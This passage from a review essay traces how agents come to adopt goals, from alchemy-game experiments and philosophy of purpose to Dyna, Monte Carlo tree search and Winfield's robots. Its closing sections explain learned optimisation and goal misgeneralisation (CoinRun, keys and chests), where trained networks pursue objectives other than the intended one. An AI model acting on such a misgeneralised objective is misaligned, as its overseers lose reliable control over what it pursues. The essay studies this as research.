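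The best model of their choices used the player's recent success rate with each potion, *s*, and the share of its possible recipes still untried, *d*, which drops to zero once the player finds the right one. The chance of choosing a potion is proportional to e^(*as* + *bd*), where *a* and *b* are weights fitted to each player. Both weights were negative on average, so players preferred potions they had not yet mastered but were close to solving.

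Take *a* = −4 and *b* = −3, which are near the averages, and suppose there are only three potions, each with 12 possible recipes. Ignoring the gradual way in which the model updates its estimates, the chances are roughly these:

| Potion | *s* | *d* | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet attempted | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Nine wrong recipes ruled out | 0 | 0.25 | 87% |
| Already solved | 1 | 0 | 3% |

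When Molinaro and colleagues compared models, the one with latent progress received 63% of the weight across players, and the one with observed progress received 12%. Players still differed a good deal, with eight mostly repeating a few potions they could already make and others switching around with no apparent plan.

The results leave some doubt about whether people want progress or just want to finish what they have started, since *d* measures how close they are to the end. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) think a formula for observed progress should count the size of a change whether performance has risen or fallen, since a sudden decline can also be a sign that there is something to learn. They call for new experiments to distinguish the competing interpretations.

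Not every capable problem-solver prefers nearly solved problems. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ran five language models 50 times each on a text version of the game and compared them with the same 175 people. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Asking them to reason step by step or to answer as students did not help much. The models dated from 2025, and some ran with little reasoning, but a later model that played the game on screen showed the same overall pattern. Training on human writing had evidently not led the models to choose goals as people do.

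Learning progress also bears on the regress of standards. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, point out that if an agent's goals determine what it values, saying that the agent selects goals by their value is circular. A player who chooses goals by learning progress avoids this circle, because she does not have to value the blue potion before choosing it. She needs only a general liking for getting closer to solutions, which presumably came from natural selection, earlier rewards or both.

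This makes learning progress one of the better explanations of how someone could come to work on a proof that will bring her nothing. But the explanation works best when she can tell how much remains. Unlike a player with 12 recipes to try, a mathematician with an unsolved problem doesn't know how many approaches there are, so her sense of progress may be little more than hope.

### Whether goals must be conscious

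The people who invented games could state their goals because the experiment required it, but the definition of a projected goal does not require that the agent be able to state it. Gulz likewise treats the ability to plan as independent of whether one is aware of planning or can report it. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has learned to dislike shows that it represents the food, but we have no way to ask whether it is conscious of doing so.

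Some psychologists have claimed that people can adopt goals without knowing it. In a well-known study published in 2001, John Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues gave students a word-search puzzle containing either words such as "strive" and "succeed" or neutral words. Those who had seen the achievement words did better on later puzzles. In another experiment, more than half of those shown achievement words kept working after a signal to stop, compared with about a fifth of the others. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal of performing well, which guided the students' behaviour without their awareness. Using words in this way to activate a goal is called goal priming.

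Christine Harris and colleagues (2013) tried to repeat the puzzle result. They found no effect in 98 people, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction. The original paper had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, so they added one, tested 66 more people, and again found no effect.

Surveys of the research are more favourable. Evan Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies of how incidentally presented words affect behaviour and found a modest average effect, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the primed goal mattered to the participants. Such surveys can miss failed studies that were never published, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for this. Weingarten and colleagues thought publication bias had inflated their estimate only slightly. The failed direct replications are a reason to be less confident,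 especially about the famous puzzle experiment.

Even a reliable effect would not show that people had adopted a new goal without knowing it. The students had already agreed to solve puzzles, and most of them probably wanted to do reasonably well. The words might have strengthened that existing goal without their noticing. To show unconscious adoption, an experimenter would have to give people a goal they did not have before, and show that they tried new ways to reach it when the usual ones failed and that they could not report having it.

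## Philosophical accounts of which goals an agent adopts, 1962–2026

### The regress of standards

The students who played the alchemy game did not choose to like getting closer to a recipe. Every planner needs some standard that it did not get by planning, and the same argument applies to any way of selecting goals:

1. An agent selects a goal only if it ranks that goal above some alternative by a standard it already has.
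2. If the agent also selected that standard, it did so by another standard that it already had.
3. An agent has made only a finite number of selections.
4. Therefore, the agent has at least one standard that it did not select.

The word "already" rules out a circle, since an agent can't use a standard before it has it. But the conclusion still allows an agent to have many unselected standards, and allows them to change over its life. These standards need not be goals, since a liking for sweetness would be enough.

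Philosophers disagree about where the regress ends. Some trace the unselected standards to natural selection. Others think a person can check each goal against the others, so that no goal has to be the final standard. Others reject the first premise for many important goals, because they think people often reach a new goal by working out what an old, vague one consists of.

### Purposes that come from selection

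If the regress ends in natural selection, a process without aims must have left us with purposes. The usual explanation begins with cases simpler than human goals, such as a honeybee's stinger, which is for protecting the colony although nobody designed it. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with proposing in 1970 that stingers are for protecting colonies because they did so in the past, and bees have them now as a result. This also explains how a trait can fail at its purpose. A damaged stinger is still for protecting the colony, because its purpose depends on its history.

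The history that gives a thing its function has to include selection. Larry Wright suggested in 1973 that a thing's function is whichever of its effects helps explain why it is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The leak persists because it knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it, but that is hardly what the leak is for. In the 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan avoided such cases by requiring that selection favoured the trait over alternatives because of the effect, which excludes the leak because it had no competitors.

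Most philosophers who accept this theory have thought only of selection over generations. But part of the brain responds specially to written words, and writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a region for reading. Garson therefore extends the theory so that a trait's function is the activity that helped it to reproduce, or simply to persist, at the expense of others in the same biological population.

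The word "persist" extends Garson's theory to connections between nerve cells, which do not reproduce. In a model of learning that the zoologist J. Z. Young published in 1964, an animal's connections at first produce various actions at random. When one succeeds, a signal strengthens the connection behind it and weakens the connections behind contrary actions. On Garson's theory, the surviving connection acquires a purpose during the animal's life. Conditioned actions can acquire purposes in the same way, so when Thorndike's cats licked themselves to get out of the box, the licking was for getting out, although it did not evolve for that purpose.

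Garson requires a population because things can outlast one another without competing. Hard rocks on a beach survive longer than soft ones, but one rock's fate doesn't affect another's, so their hardness has no purpose. Connections in the brain do seem to affect one another. In normal cats, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for months, very few cells responded to it afterwards. Closing both eyes did less harm to each eye's connections than closing only that eye, which suggests that the open eye's connections had displaced the closed eye's.

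Garson suggests that purposes produced by different kinds of selection may conflict in drug addiction. The reward from drugs may have strengthened the neural connections behind an addict's craving. If so, the craving does what learning selected it to do, even though it is a malfunction by the standard of natural selection.

This theory can explain what a craving or a fear is for. It doesn't follow that the animal represents that purpose and acts to achieve it, any more than the stinger represents the colony. To explain goals as well as purposes, we need to consider an agent that makes its own plans.

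### A robot for a sleeping owner

Dennett thinks the purposes of people and machines have more in common than most philosophers admit. He imagines a drinks machine with a device that accepts American quarters. Someone ships the machine to Panama, where the local quarter-balboas were for some years struck from the same stock as quarters, so the device accepts them too. If a drinks company in Panama chooses the device because it accepts quarter-balboas, detecting them becomes its purpose and accepting an American quarter becomes an error, even though nothing inside the device has changed.

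In Dennett's next example, from the 1980s, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after it. You could build a fixed installation somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but someone might decide to put a motorway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule out of danger and find energy as it needs it. Dennett points out that both strategies exist in nature, the fixed one in plants and the mobile one in animals.

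You will be asleep, so the robot will have to make its own plans. It may have to compete or cooperate with other robots that have the same job. It will work out subsidiary goals from its situation and its task of keeping you alive, and some of these projects may last a century. Despite your best efforts, some may also be bad for you. Another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission for a different one.

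Many philosophers would say that the robot has no real purposes or thoughts of its own, only those it derives from the sleeper. Dennett replies that the same would then be true of us. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, which can't respond quickly to events and so depend on bodies that can. In this comparison, we serve our genes as the robot serves the sleeper, and we too can ignore the original mission and adopt another highest good.

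The sleeper knew what he wanted when he designed the robot, whereas genes know nothing. Dennett accepts this but thinks natural selection can still favour a design for one reason and not another. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, doubts that natural selection can take the place of a designer. He draws on Elliott Sober's argument that selection only eliminates, and so cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. For example, a female may inherit a useful trait from her mother, who had it through a mutation. Her uncle may have died because he lacked the trait, but she would have inherited it even if he had lived. Neander replies that selection over many generations does help to explain an individual's traits, partly because it affects which earlier changes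 are available for later mutations to build on.

This dispute matters less for goals than for Dennett's theory of meaning. Nanay grants that even if Sober is right about individuals, selection may explain why a trait is common in a population. That is enough to explain why most people care about food, company and their children.

The robot example also shows that what an agent is for can differ from what it wants. In 2300 the robot will still be for keeping you alive, but by then it may want something else. The same is true of human sexual desire, which spread because people who had it left more children. A couple using contraception act on that desire while preventing the effect that explains why they have it. Their goal is not to have a baby, just as a hungry animal's goal need not be to reproduce.

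Natural selection gave people a desire for sex and affection, and the couple are acting on that desire. This helps the evolutionary answer to the regress, which needs only some standards that nobody selected. But one couple may want four children and another none, even if both inherited the same likings. To explain the difference, we need to know how people combine their likings and what they have already decided to do.

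### Existing plans as a filter

The American philosopher Michael Bratman has studied how past decisions limit later ones. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that a person fills in over time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned this theory into an outline for an artificial agent in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. They wanted to avoid having the agent compare every possible action before each step, which would take so long that the world would change before it had finished.

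Suppose a woman decides to read a certain book today. She now has to work out how to get it, and she thinks of a library and a bookshop. Her intention also rules out options that would prevent her from reading it. If she plans to buy the book with cash, spending all her cash at lunch is incompatible with her plan. If she has only decided to buy it somehow, the expensive lunch remains an option, since she could pay for the book by card. More specific plans therefore rule out more options.

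A filter that blocked everything would be dangerous, so the agent can override it for important surprises. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a repair robot on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty display. The table lists their six cases.

| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What Rosie does | Was this the right policy here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Turns it up | Yes, it is far cheaper |
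| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better | Yes | Repairs it | No, deciding took more than it saved |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Yes | Replaces it as planned | No, the plan was right anyway |
| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | No | Uses its own | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | No | Uses its own | No |
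| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | No | Uses its own | Yes |

No setting of the override is right in every case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reconsidering takes Rosie 10 minutes and saves an hour on one job in four. Always reconsidering saves an average of 15 minutes per job and takes 10, so it is a good policy even though it wastes time on three jobs out of four. If reconsidering saves only 20 minutes on one job in four, the average is 5 minutes per job, so Rosie should stick to the plan.

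Bratman adds that people need plans to coordinate with others and to coordinate their own actions over time. This helps explain why two people who like the same things can end up with different goals. A man who has promised to coach a team on Thursdays won't give much thought to a choir that rehearses on Thursdays, though he might have preferred the choir if he had heard of it first.

However, the filter only checks whether an option is compatible with existing plans. A plan to spend a free afternoon counting blades of grass would pass. To choose among the remaining options, the agent has to weigh them according to its desires, which the 1988 design takes as given.

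The filter also makes it harder to explain how people come to consider a very different life. Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, suggests that mind-wandering helps by letting them explore alternative goals while they are busy with something else. Too much mind-wandering could unsettle the intentions that long projects depend on, so he proposes a model of how people can benefit from it and keep their plans stable. If he is roughly right, people can discover that they might want something else without deliberately reopening a plan.

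The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises Bratman's view that once we form an intention, we stop deliberating about the end and start thinking about how to achieve it. The abstract defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions, as model-based players do in the two-step task, and concludes that a planner selects the end and the means together.

This seems a good description of someone deciding between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, since the long drive to the sea is part of what she is comparing. It fits less well once she has booked the hotel and is only choosing a route. Either way, selecting ends and means together does not stop the regress, because the simulation still needs a way to rate its outcomes. In the two-step task, the experimenter provides that rating by paying money.

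Perhaps a person can evaluate each of their goals in light of the others, with no one goal taking priority. For example, a woman may want to write a novel, keep her job and spend the evenings with her children. When she finds that she can't do all three, she starts writing short stories on the train.

This is a realistic picture of how people revise their goals, but agreement among goals can't be the only standard. A person could remove every conflict by giving up all her goals except one. She doesn't, because she would mind losing the others. That is a standard that doesn't come from agreement among her goals. She must also have started with some goals that she had not adjusted to fit any others.

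### Goals that serve higher goals

The American control theorist William T. Powers arranged goals in a hierarchy instead. He thought organisms act to keep what they perceive close to a "reference level", as a driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane. Each level achieves its goals by setting reference levels for the level below. To get round a corner safely, for example, the driver aims for a certain speed, and to keep that speed he aims for a certain pressure on the pedal.

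Cziko combines this with variation and selection in *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, a chapter of his book *The Things We Do* (2000). He describes a driver and a chef who vary their lower goals and keep the ones that serve a higher goal. The driver, a teenager who learned in summer, meets snow for the first time. He used to take corners at 15 miles an hour and doesn't know how much slower he now has to go, so he tries different speeds. The chef is inventing a shrimp dish and finds that four tablespoons of shallots make it too bland and six make it too strong. He can try five, or keep the six and add more wine.

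People can also do this in imagination. Cziko describes planning a dinner for ten guests, some of whom don't get along, by picturing different seating plans and rejecting those that put enemies within reach of each other. This is second-level selection, but the candidates are now goals for where each guest should sit, and the planner chooses among them to meet the goal of a peaceful dinner.

In his view, the most basic goals in the hierarchy also come from natural selection, and an organism that keeps failing to reach a goal varies the goals below it. His account explains better than the evolutionary theory alone why people's goals differ so much, since there are many ways to serve a basic goal and each person finds only some of them.

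Cziko gives the example of a teenage boy who last month spent hours in the gym getting fit for football, and now spends them playing the guitar. Cziko says such changes require selecting lower goals to achieve higher ones, but he doesn't say which higher goal is at work here. We might guess that the boy wants other teenagers to admire him, but we could think of some such goal after almost any change. Powers proposed testing such guesses by disturbing the thing an organism supposedly controls and seeing whether the organism acts to restore it. If the boy wants admiration, losing it should make him try something else, and getting it reliably from another source should make him practise less.

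### Whether people can deliberate about final ends

Many philosophers have held that reasoning can only find means. Aristotle said that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. On the familiar reading of him, given in the Gifford lecture *The Psychology of Moral Action*, a person already desires an end and chooses the means that deliberation has shown to be most likely to achieve it. Philosophers now associate the view mainly with David Hume, who thought that reason serves the passions and cannot by itself produce a motive. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines his version as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends cannot.

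The Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai attacked this view in his 1962 paper "Deliberation is of Ends". He argued that finding the best means to a settled end is only calculation. We deliberate in the full sense when pursuing one end would damage another, and we have to decide how much each matters to us. Aristotle's doctor might not ask whether to heal, but if his patient is a pianist and the safest operation would remove one of her fingers, she has to ask how much playing matters to her.

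A Humean can say that the pianist is just finding out which of two existing desires is stronger, but this reply works less well when the end is vague. Wiggins (1980) argues in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, first published in the 1970s, that Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about means "what is towards the end". This includes what would count as achieving the end as well as ways of causing it. Someone who wants an interesting holiday, for example, first has to decide what an interesting holiday would be for her.

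Wiggins supports his reading with Aristotle's remark that choices show a person's character better than actions do. A self-indulgent man's choices reveal his mistaken idea of a good life, so they must express some specification of that end. If people chose only means, their choices would mostly show how clever they were.

The American philosopher Henry Richardson developed this into a general theory in his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). In one part, *Ends in deliberation* (online 2012), he answers the claim that deliberation by definition can't concern ends. In his theory, a person specifies an end by adding details, such as what, when, how and with whom, so that whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. "Do useful work" might become "teach mathematics", and later "teach mathematics to adults who left school early".

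Many other specifications were possible, so the agent needs a reason to choose this one. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends specifying ends according to how they fit together, and extends the method to ultimate ends. A man who cares about fairness and enjoys explaining things may find that teaching adults suits both better than writing textbooks would. Fit is a more demanding test than Bratman's filter, because an end can be compatible with all of a person's other ends and still be unrelated to them.

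Bernard Williams showed in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) how much of this a Humean can accept. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if deliberation could lead her to do it from motives she already has. But he understood deliberation broadly, to include deciding what would make an entertaining evening, finding a way to combine several desires, and imagining something so vividly that a new desire arises. So Humeans can agree that people think about ends, but they deny that thinking alone could make someone adopt an end that had no basis in what she already cared about.

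Fehige gives a more specific account of caring about something. Roughly, a person cares about an outcome if she would be pleased when she fully represented it to herself. This is close to Dewey's view that people respond to the scene they imagine. It does not make pleasure the only goal. For example, the thought of flowers growing on his grave could please Fehige now, although he will never see them. The account solves Bain's difficulty with the cathedral builder, who need not expect any pleasure from the finished building as long as he likes the thought of its standing there.

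However, people often take up a goal before they can represent it fully. Someone who has never made music can't vividly imagine playing well in ten years. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate music that she doesn't yet enjoy much. The student sees that the music has some value, but not yet clearly what it is. Callard thinks she can act rationally on this partial grasp, although it wouldn't satisfy someone who demanded a full reason in advance. A Humean can reply that the student already wants to become a person who loves music. That may be true, but it explains little, because this want is no easier to account for than the goal itself.

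David Schmidtz suggested another way of choosing a final goal in "Choosing Ends" (1994). A young woman may want a career she can care about. She compares several, becomes a nurse, and comes to care about nursing for its own sake. She chose nursing in order to have a career to care about, but she doesn't nurse her patients for that reason. So a person can choose a final goal for the sake of something else, provided she later pursues it for itself. This answers the objection that nothing could guide a choice among final goals because they serve no further goal.

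It doesn't remove the last step of the regress. Either the young woman did not choose to want something to care about, or she had some other motive for choosing it. Wiggins and Richardson don't give an example of deliberation that starts from no concerns, either. The Humeans are therefore right that deliberation starts from existing concerns, but their opponents are right that these can be as vague as wanting a good life. In that case, most of what a person pursues depends on how she makes that want more specific.

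### Goals that other people supply

In this account, nobody has to invent their own goals. Nursing already existed when the young woman took it as her goal, and most people likewise find their goals already described, with schools that teach people how to reach them and names for those who succeed.

In his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, Campbell (1975) told psychologists to take cultural inheritance more seriously. He said that people get dispositions from their genes, from what has been rewarded in their own lives, and from their culture, through example, indoctrination and the limits it sets on what they can see and do. He quoted the biologist C. H. Waddington's suggestion that evolution has made children eager to absorb the beliefs around them before adolescence.

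Campbell thought that selection had also shaped these traditions. Some groups conquered or converted others, and groups often copied neighbours who seemed to be doing well. A useful custom could spread this way even if the people who kept it didn't know why it was useful, so a tradition could contain knowledge that none of its followers had. He compared this to the eye, which works although none of its cells understands seeing.

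The case is stronger for tools than for goals. It is easy to see that one axe cuts better than another, but much harder to see whether a group prospers because its members value courage, so groups that copy a successful neighbour may copy the wrong customs. Campbell also says that people must pass on the useless parts of a tradition with the useful ones because they can't tell them apart, and that some customs, such as military patriotism, may have become harmful since they spread. He called the address speculation, which reasonably describes its claims about how particular values evolved.

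The tradition's usefulness matters less for an individual's goals, though. Culture supplies candidate goals that a person could not have thought of alone, such as becoming a nurse or proving a theorem. It often supplies part of the selector too, because people who grew up in the tradition admire those who succeed. The regress can therefore also reach a standard that the agent did not choose through culture. That standard may have come from selection among groups, or just from what earlier people happened to enjoy.

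### Taking up the guitar

Suppose Cziko's teenager is choosing between another season of football and joining two friends who need a guitarist. He likes company, being admired and the sound of the guitar. Natural selection may have given him the first two likings, and perhaps the third, but all three existed long before electric guitars. Other people provided the guitar, the songs and the idea of a band.

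He has promised to train every afternoon, so he would normally dismiss the band without much thought. But he learns that the coach is leaving, which in Bratman's terms triggers the override, and he compares the two plans. He feels little when he pictures another winter in the gym, but is pleased when he pictures playing with his friends. Before this, he had only a vague wish to be good at something with other people, and now playing in this band seems to be what he wants.

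Millikan's theory would give even a new goal like this a purpose. She points out that a chameleon can produce a pattern no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern is still for concealment, because the mechanism that produced it is. Likewise, the boy's new goal might get its purpose from whatever capacity produced it. But that could be a capacity for making friends, gaining status or learning difficult skills. Garson raises the same problem about the brain region for reading, which might get its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes or from one for communicating. The boy can make his decision without settling which capacity produced his goal.

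What he does when the band breaks up matters more. If he sells the guitar and looks for another way to be noticed, playing was probably an instrumental goal. If he keeps practising with nobody to hear him, he has probably come to want to play for its own sake. He may not be able to say when that happened, and may never have decided it.

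## Planning programs and learned objectives, 1990–2026

### Practising on a model

Nobody can directly observe what the teenager with the guitar wants. Planning programs are easier to study because programmers wrote either the standard a program uses to rate outcomes or the procedure that produced it. An early example is Dyna, which the American computer scientist Richard Sutton described in papers of 1990 and 1991. He called planning "trying things in your head" and cited Craik and Dennett for the idea.

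Dyna stores a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow. After acting, it adds the reward it has just received to a slightly reduced value for the best action now available, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total. It also builds a model by recording what each action led to. Between real actions, it picks remembered situations and actions, looks up their results in the model, and updates its values as if it had just taken those actions.

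Suppose a robot is three steps from its charger and gets a reward of 1 for arriving. All its values start at 0, it multiplies future values by 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target. After the first trip, the last step is worth 0.5 and the other two are still worth 0. If the robot learned only from real trips, the middle step would gain value on the second trip and the first step on the third. With a model, it can rehearse the middle step immediately, raising its value to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Rehearsing the first step then raises its value to about 0.1, so all three steps have positive value after one real trip.

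Sutton and Andrew Barto give results for a small maze in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. Without simulated steps, the program needed about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. With 5 simulated steps for each real one, it needed about five runs, and with 50 it needed three.

Dyna selects by predicted consequences, but it doesn't have to compare actions just before choosing. Its imagined trials change its habits, much as real trials changed those of Thorndike's cats. It can also keep practising with an outdated model. If a shortcut opens where the model has a wall, the program may keep to the old route indefinitely, like the man who walks round the frozen lake all winter. Sutton's remedy was a bonus for actions the program had not tried for a long time. The bonus works as a simple kind of curiosity, which the programmer also supplied.

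### Searching a tree of moves

Programs that play board games usually plan when it is their turn to move. Many use Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006 for Go. The program starts from the current position and follows moves it has already examined until it reaches a new position. It then estimates how the game would end from there, originally by playing random moves to the finish. It adds the result to the running average of every move along the way. After thousands of simulations, the program typically plays the move it has examined most often.

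The program has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it knows little about. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári also published in 2006, is to try the action with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that began with this action, n is the number of those simulations, and N is the total across all actions. The constant c determines how much weight the program gives to uncertainty. The second term is large for an action the program has seldom tried and shrinks each time the program tries it.

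Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, that c is 1, and that the program has run 30 simulations:

| Action | Simulations (n) | Average result (Q) | √(ln 30 / n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If that simulation ends in a loss, B's average falls to 5/11, or about 0.45. B's total is then 1.013 and A's is 1.014, so the program goes back to A. If the simulation ends in a win, B's total rises to about 1.10 and the program tries B again.

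This is clearly selection among imagined actions, and the records show every candidate the program considered. But the search can change only its estimates. A win counts as 1 throughout, and no simulation result can raise the value assigned to a draw. If the programmers counted a loss as 1 instead, the same search would favor moves likely to lose.

Later programs learned much of what programmers had previously supplied. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned its own model of each game and how to evaluate positions. A learned evaluation is a vicarious selector in Campbell's sense, since it replaces playing the game to the end. The rules of the game still determined what counted as winning.

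### Robots that test their next move

The British roboticist Alan Winfield has built robots with what he calls a consequence engine, partly inspired by Dennett's tower. The engine, described in Winfield and Blackmore's *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), contains a simulation of the robot, a copy of the program that controls it, and a model of the objects and other robots nearby. Every half second, it typically generates about 30 possible next actions, simulates each one ten seconds into the future, and evaluates the results. Each round covers about five minutes of simulated time.

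In one experiment, two of these robots approached each other from opposite sides of an arena. Four times out of five they passed smoothly, usually because one predicted a collision and turned first. In the other trials both turned the same way and blocked each other again, like two people in a corridor, before they got past.

Winfield and Blackmore classify the robots as Popperian but not Skinnerian, because the robots test actions internally but do not learn from reward. They clear their stored results after each round. The robots therefore have the Popperian level of Dennett's tower without the Skinnerian level below it. This shows that a planner need not itself be conditioned, but not that planning could have evolved without conditioning, since engineers supplied the knowledge that an animal would have to inherit or learn.

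The robots also meet Godfrey-Smith's condition more plainly than any animal does, because an engineer can point to the consequence-assessor. The purpose the engineer gave it determines what it accepts. The robots kept themselves safe under one purpose and moved to protect a second robot, which was standing in for a human, under another.

### How training can produce a selector

Engineers train a neural network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's many weights in whatever direction improves the network's score on a chosen measure. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked whether this process could produce a network that itself searches among possible actions, and if so, by what standard it would choose.

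*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in because someone chose a design that does so, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do it. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The training program's standard is the "base objective". If the trained network is itself an optimiser, its own objective is the "mesa-objective", which this report calls a learned objective. The forum post *Evolutions Building Evolutions* connects this to Dennett's tower, describing it as the accidental creation of an extra layer of generate and test.

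Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour such a network. Suppose that training can do a total amount of selecting, P, and that the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behaviour. Training can prepare a response for every situation, or it can spend some of its effort on giving the network an ability to search. If enough searching ability to do an amount x of selecting uses up f(x) of the training effort, each situation receives a total of

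(P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is each situation's share of the prepared responses. The second does not depend on N, because the network can apply its whole ability to whichever situation it is in. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 kinds of situation, prepared responses alone provide 200 for each, whereas putting everything into search provides only 100. With 100 kinds, prepared responses provide 10 each and search still provides 100. Search provides more once there are more than 10 kinds.

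They call this a toy model, and its assumption that every situation needs entirely different behaviour is unrealistic. But the reasoning agrees with the example of the eight paths, where a fixed route was useless to an animal that suddenly needed salt. They also give reasons why training might not produce search. Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses. A half-built search procedure may be useless, so training, which works by small improvements, might never reach a complete one. And if the network has little time to respond, prepared responses have an advantage over search.

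A network that searches could learn the wrong standard for judging plans. Suppose a program learns to reach doors in a series of mazes where every door is red. Looking for doors and looking for red things earn the same reward, so the reward cannot determine which one the program learns. The difference appears only when the program enters a maze with a blue door and a red chair.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, and it produced brains that plan. But people care little about how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. In this comparison natural selection is the training process, and human wants are the learned objective.

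### Whether reward or evolution is a good guide

In his 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Alex Turner argued that reward changes a system during training but need not become what the system wants. In his example, someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led the robot to pick up the rubbish. If the robot later works out how the button functions, it could consider pressing it. But its training has not strengthened any tendency to care about the button, so it may keep putting rubbish in the bin.

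This is close to Thorndike's law of effect. The law turned out to be incomplete for animals, since Adams and Dickinson's rats did represent the food they were working for. Reward can therefore produce either a habit or a projected goal. Turner is right that we can't infer that a system wants reward just because it was trained with reward. But his argument is weaker for a system like Dyna, which explicitly predicts reward and chooses actions by how much reward it predicts.

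Quintin Pope criticised the comparison with evolution in essays of 2022 and 2023. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's ways of learning and its sources of pleasure and pain, but it does not adjust the connections in an adult's brain. Training does adjust the network that will act, so Pope thinks a better comparison is with what a person learns in one lifetime. People like ice cream, for example, because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. Their ancestors didn't want it because they had never had any. On Pope's view, people with different experiences learned to like different things, and no goal formed in one environment was carried into another.

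Pope's account of the mechanism fits the experiments on incentive learning, in which rats had to taste a food to learn its value. Training also differs from natural selection in how changes arise. Natural selection keeps mutations that happen to help, whereas most training programs calculate which way to change each weight, which gives more direct control over the result.

The comparison still shows that selection by one standard can produce a planner that uses different ones, like the couple using contraception. But it is almost no evidence of how often this will happen in machines, or how much the standards will differ. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Experiments on trained systems are better evidence.

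### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

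They call this goal misgeneralisation. The network keeps its skills in the new levels but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Goal misgeneralisation differs from ordinary incompetence, in which a network does nothing sensible in an unfamiliar level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The network's skill at avoiding monsters could explain this small difference. In one level, the network jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

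The network might have learned to head for the wall rather than to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The network also has a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. It is therefore not obvious whether we should describe the system's goal as running right, which fits its movements, or reaching the wall, which fits the critic's estimates.

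In another of their games, the network opened chests with keys and got a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the network usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The network's behavior resembles that of Bain's miser, who comes to want money for its own sake. But the miser can think about money when there is none in sight, and the experiment doesn't show that the network could do the same with keys.

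Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate the kind of learned optimisation that Hubinger and colleagues describe. A habit of running right, formed as Thorndike's law would predict, explains the CoinRun result without assuming that the agent represents a goal. The experiment shows that a reward can fit several standards and that the one a network acquires may be the easiest to learn.

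More varied training greatly reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), networks trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level later found coins anywhere.

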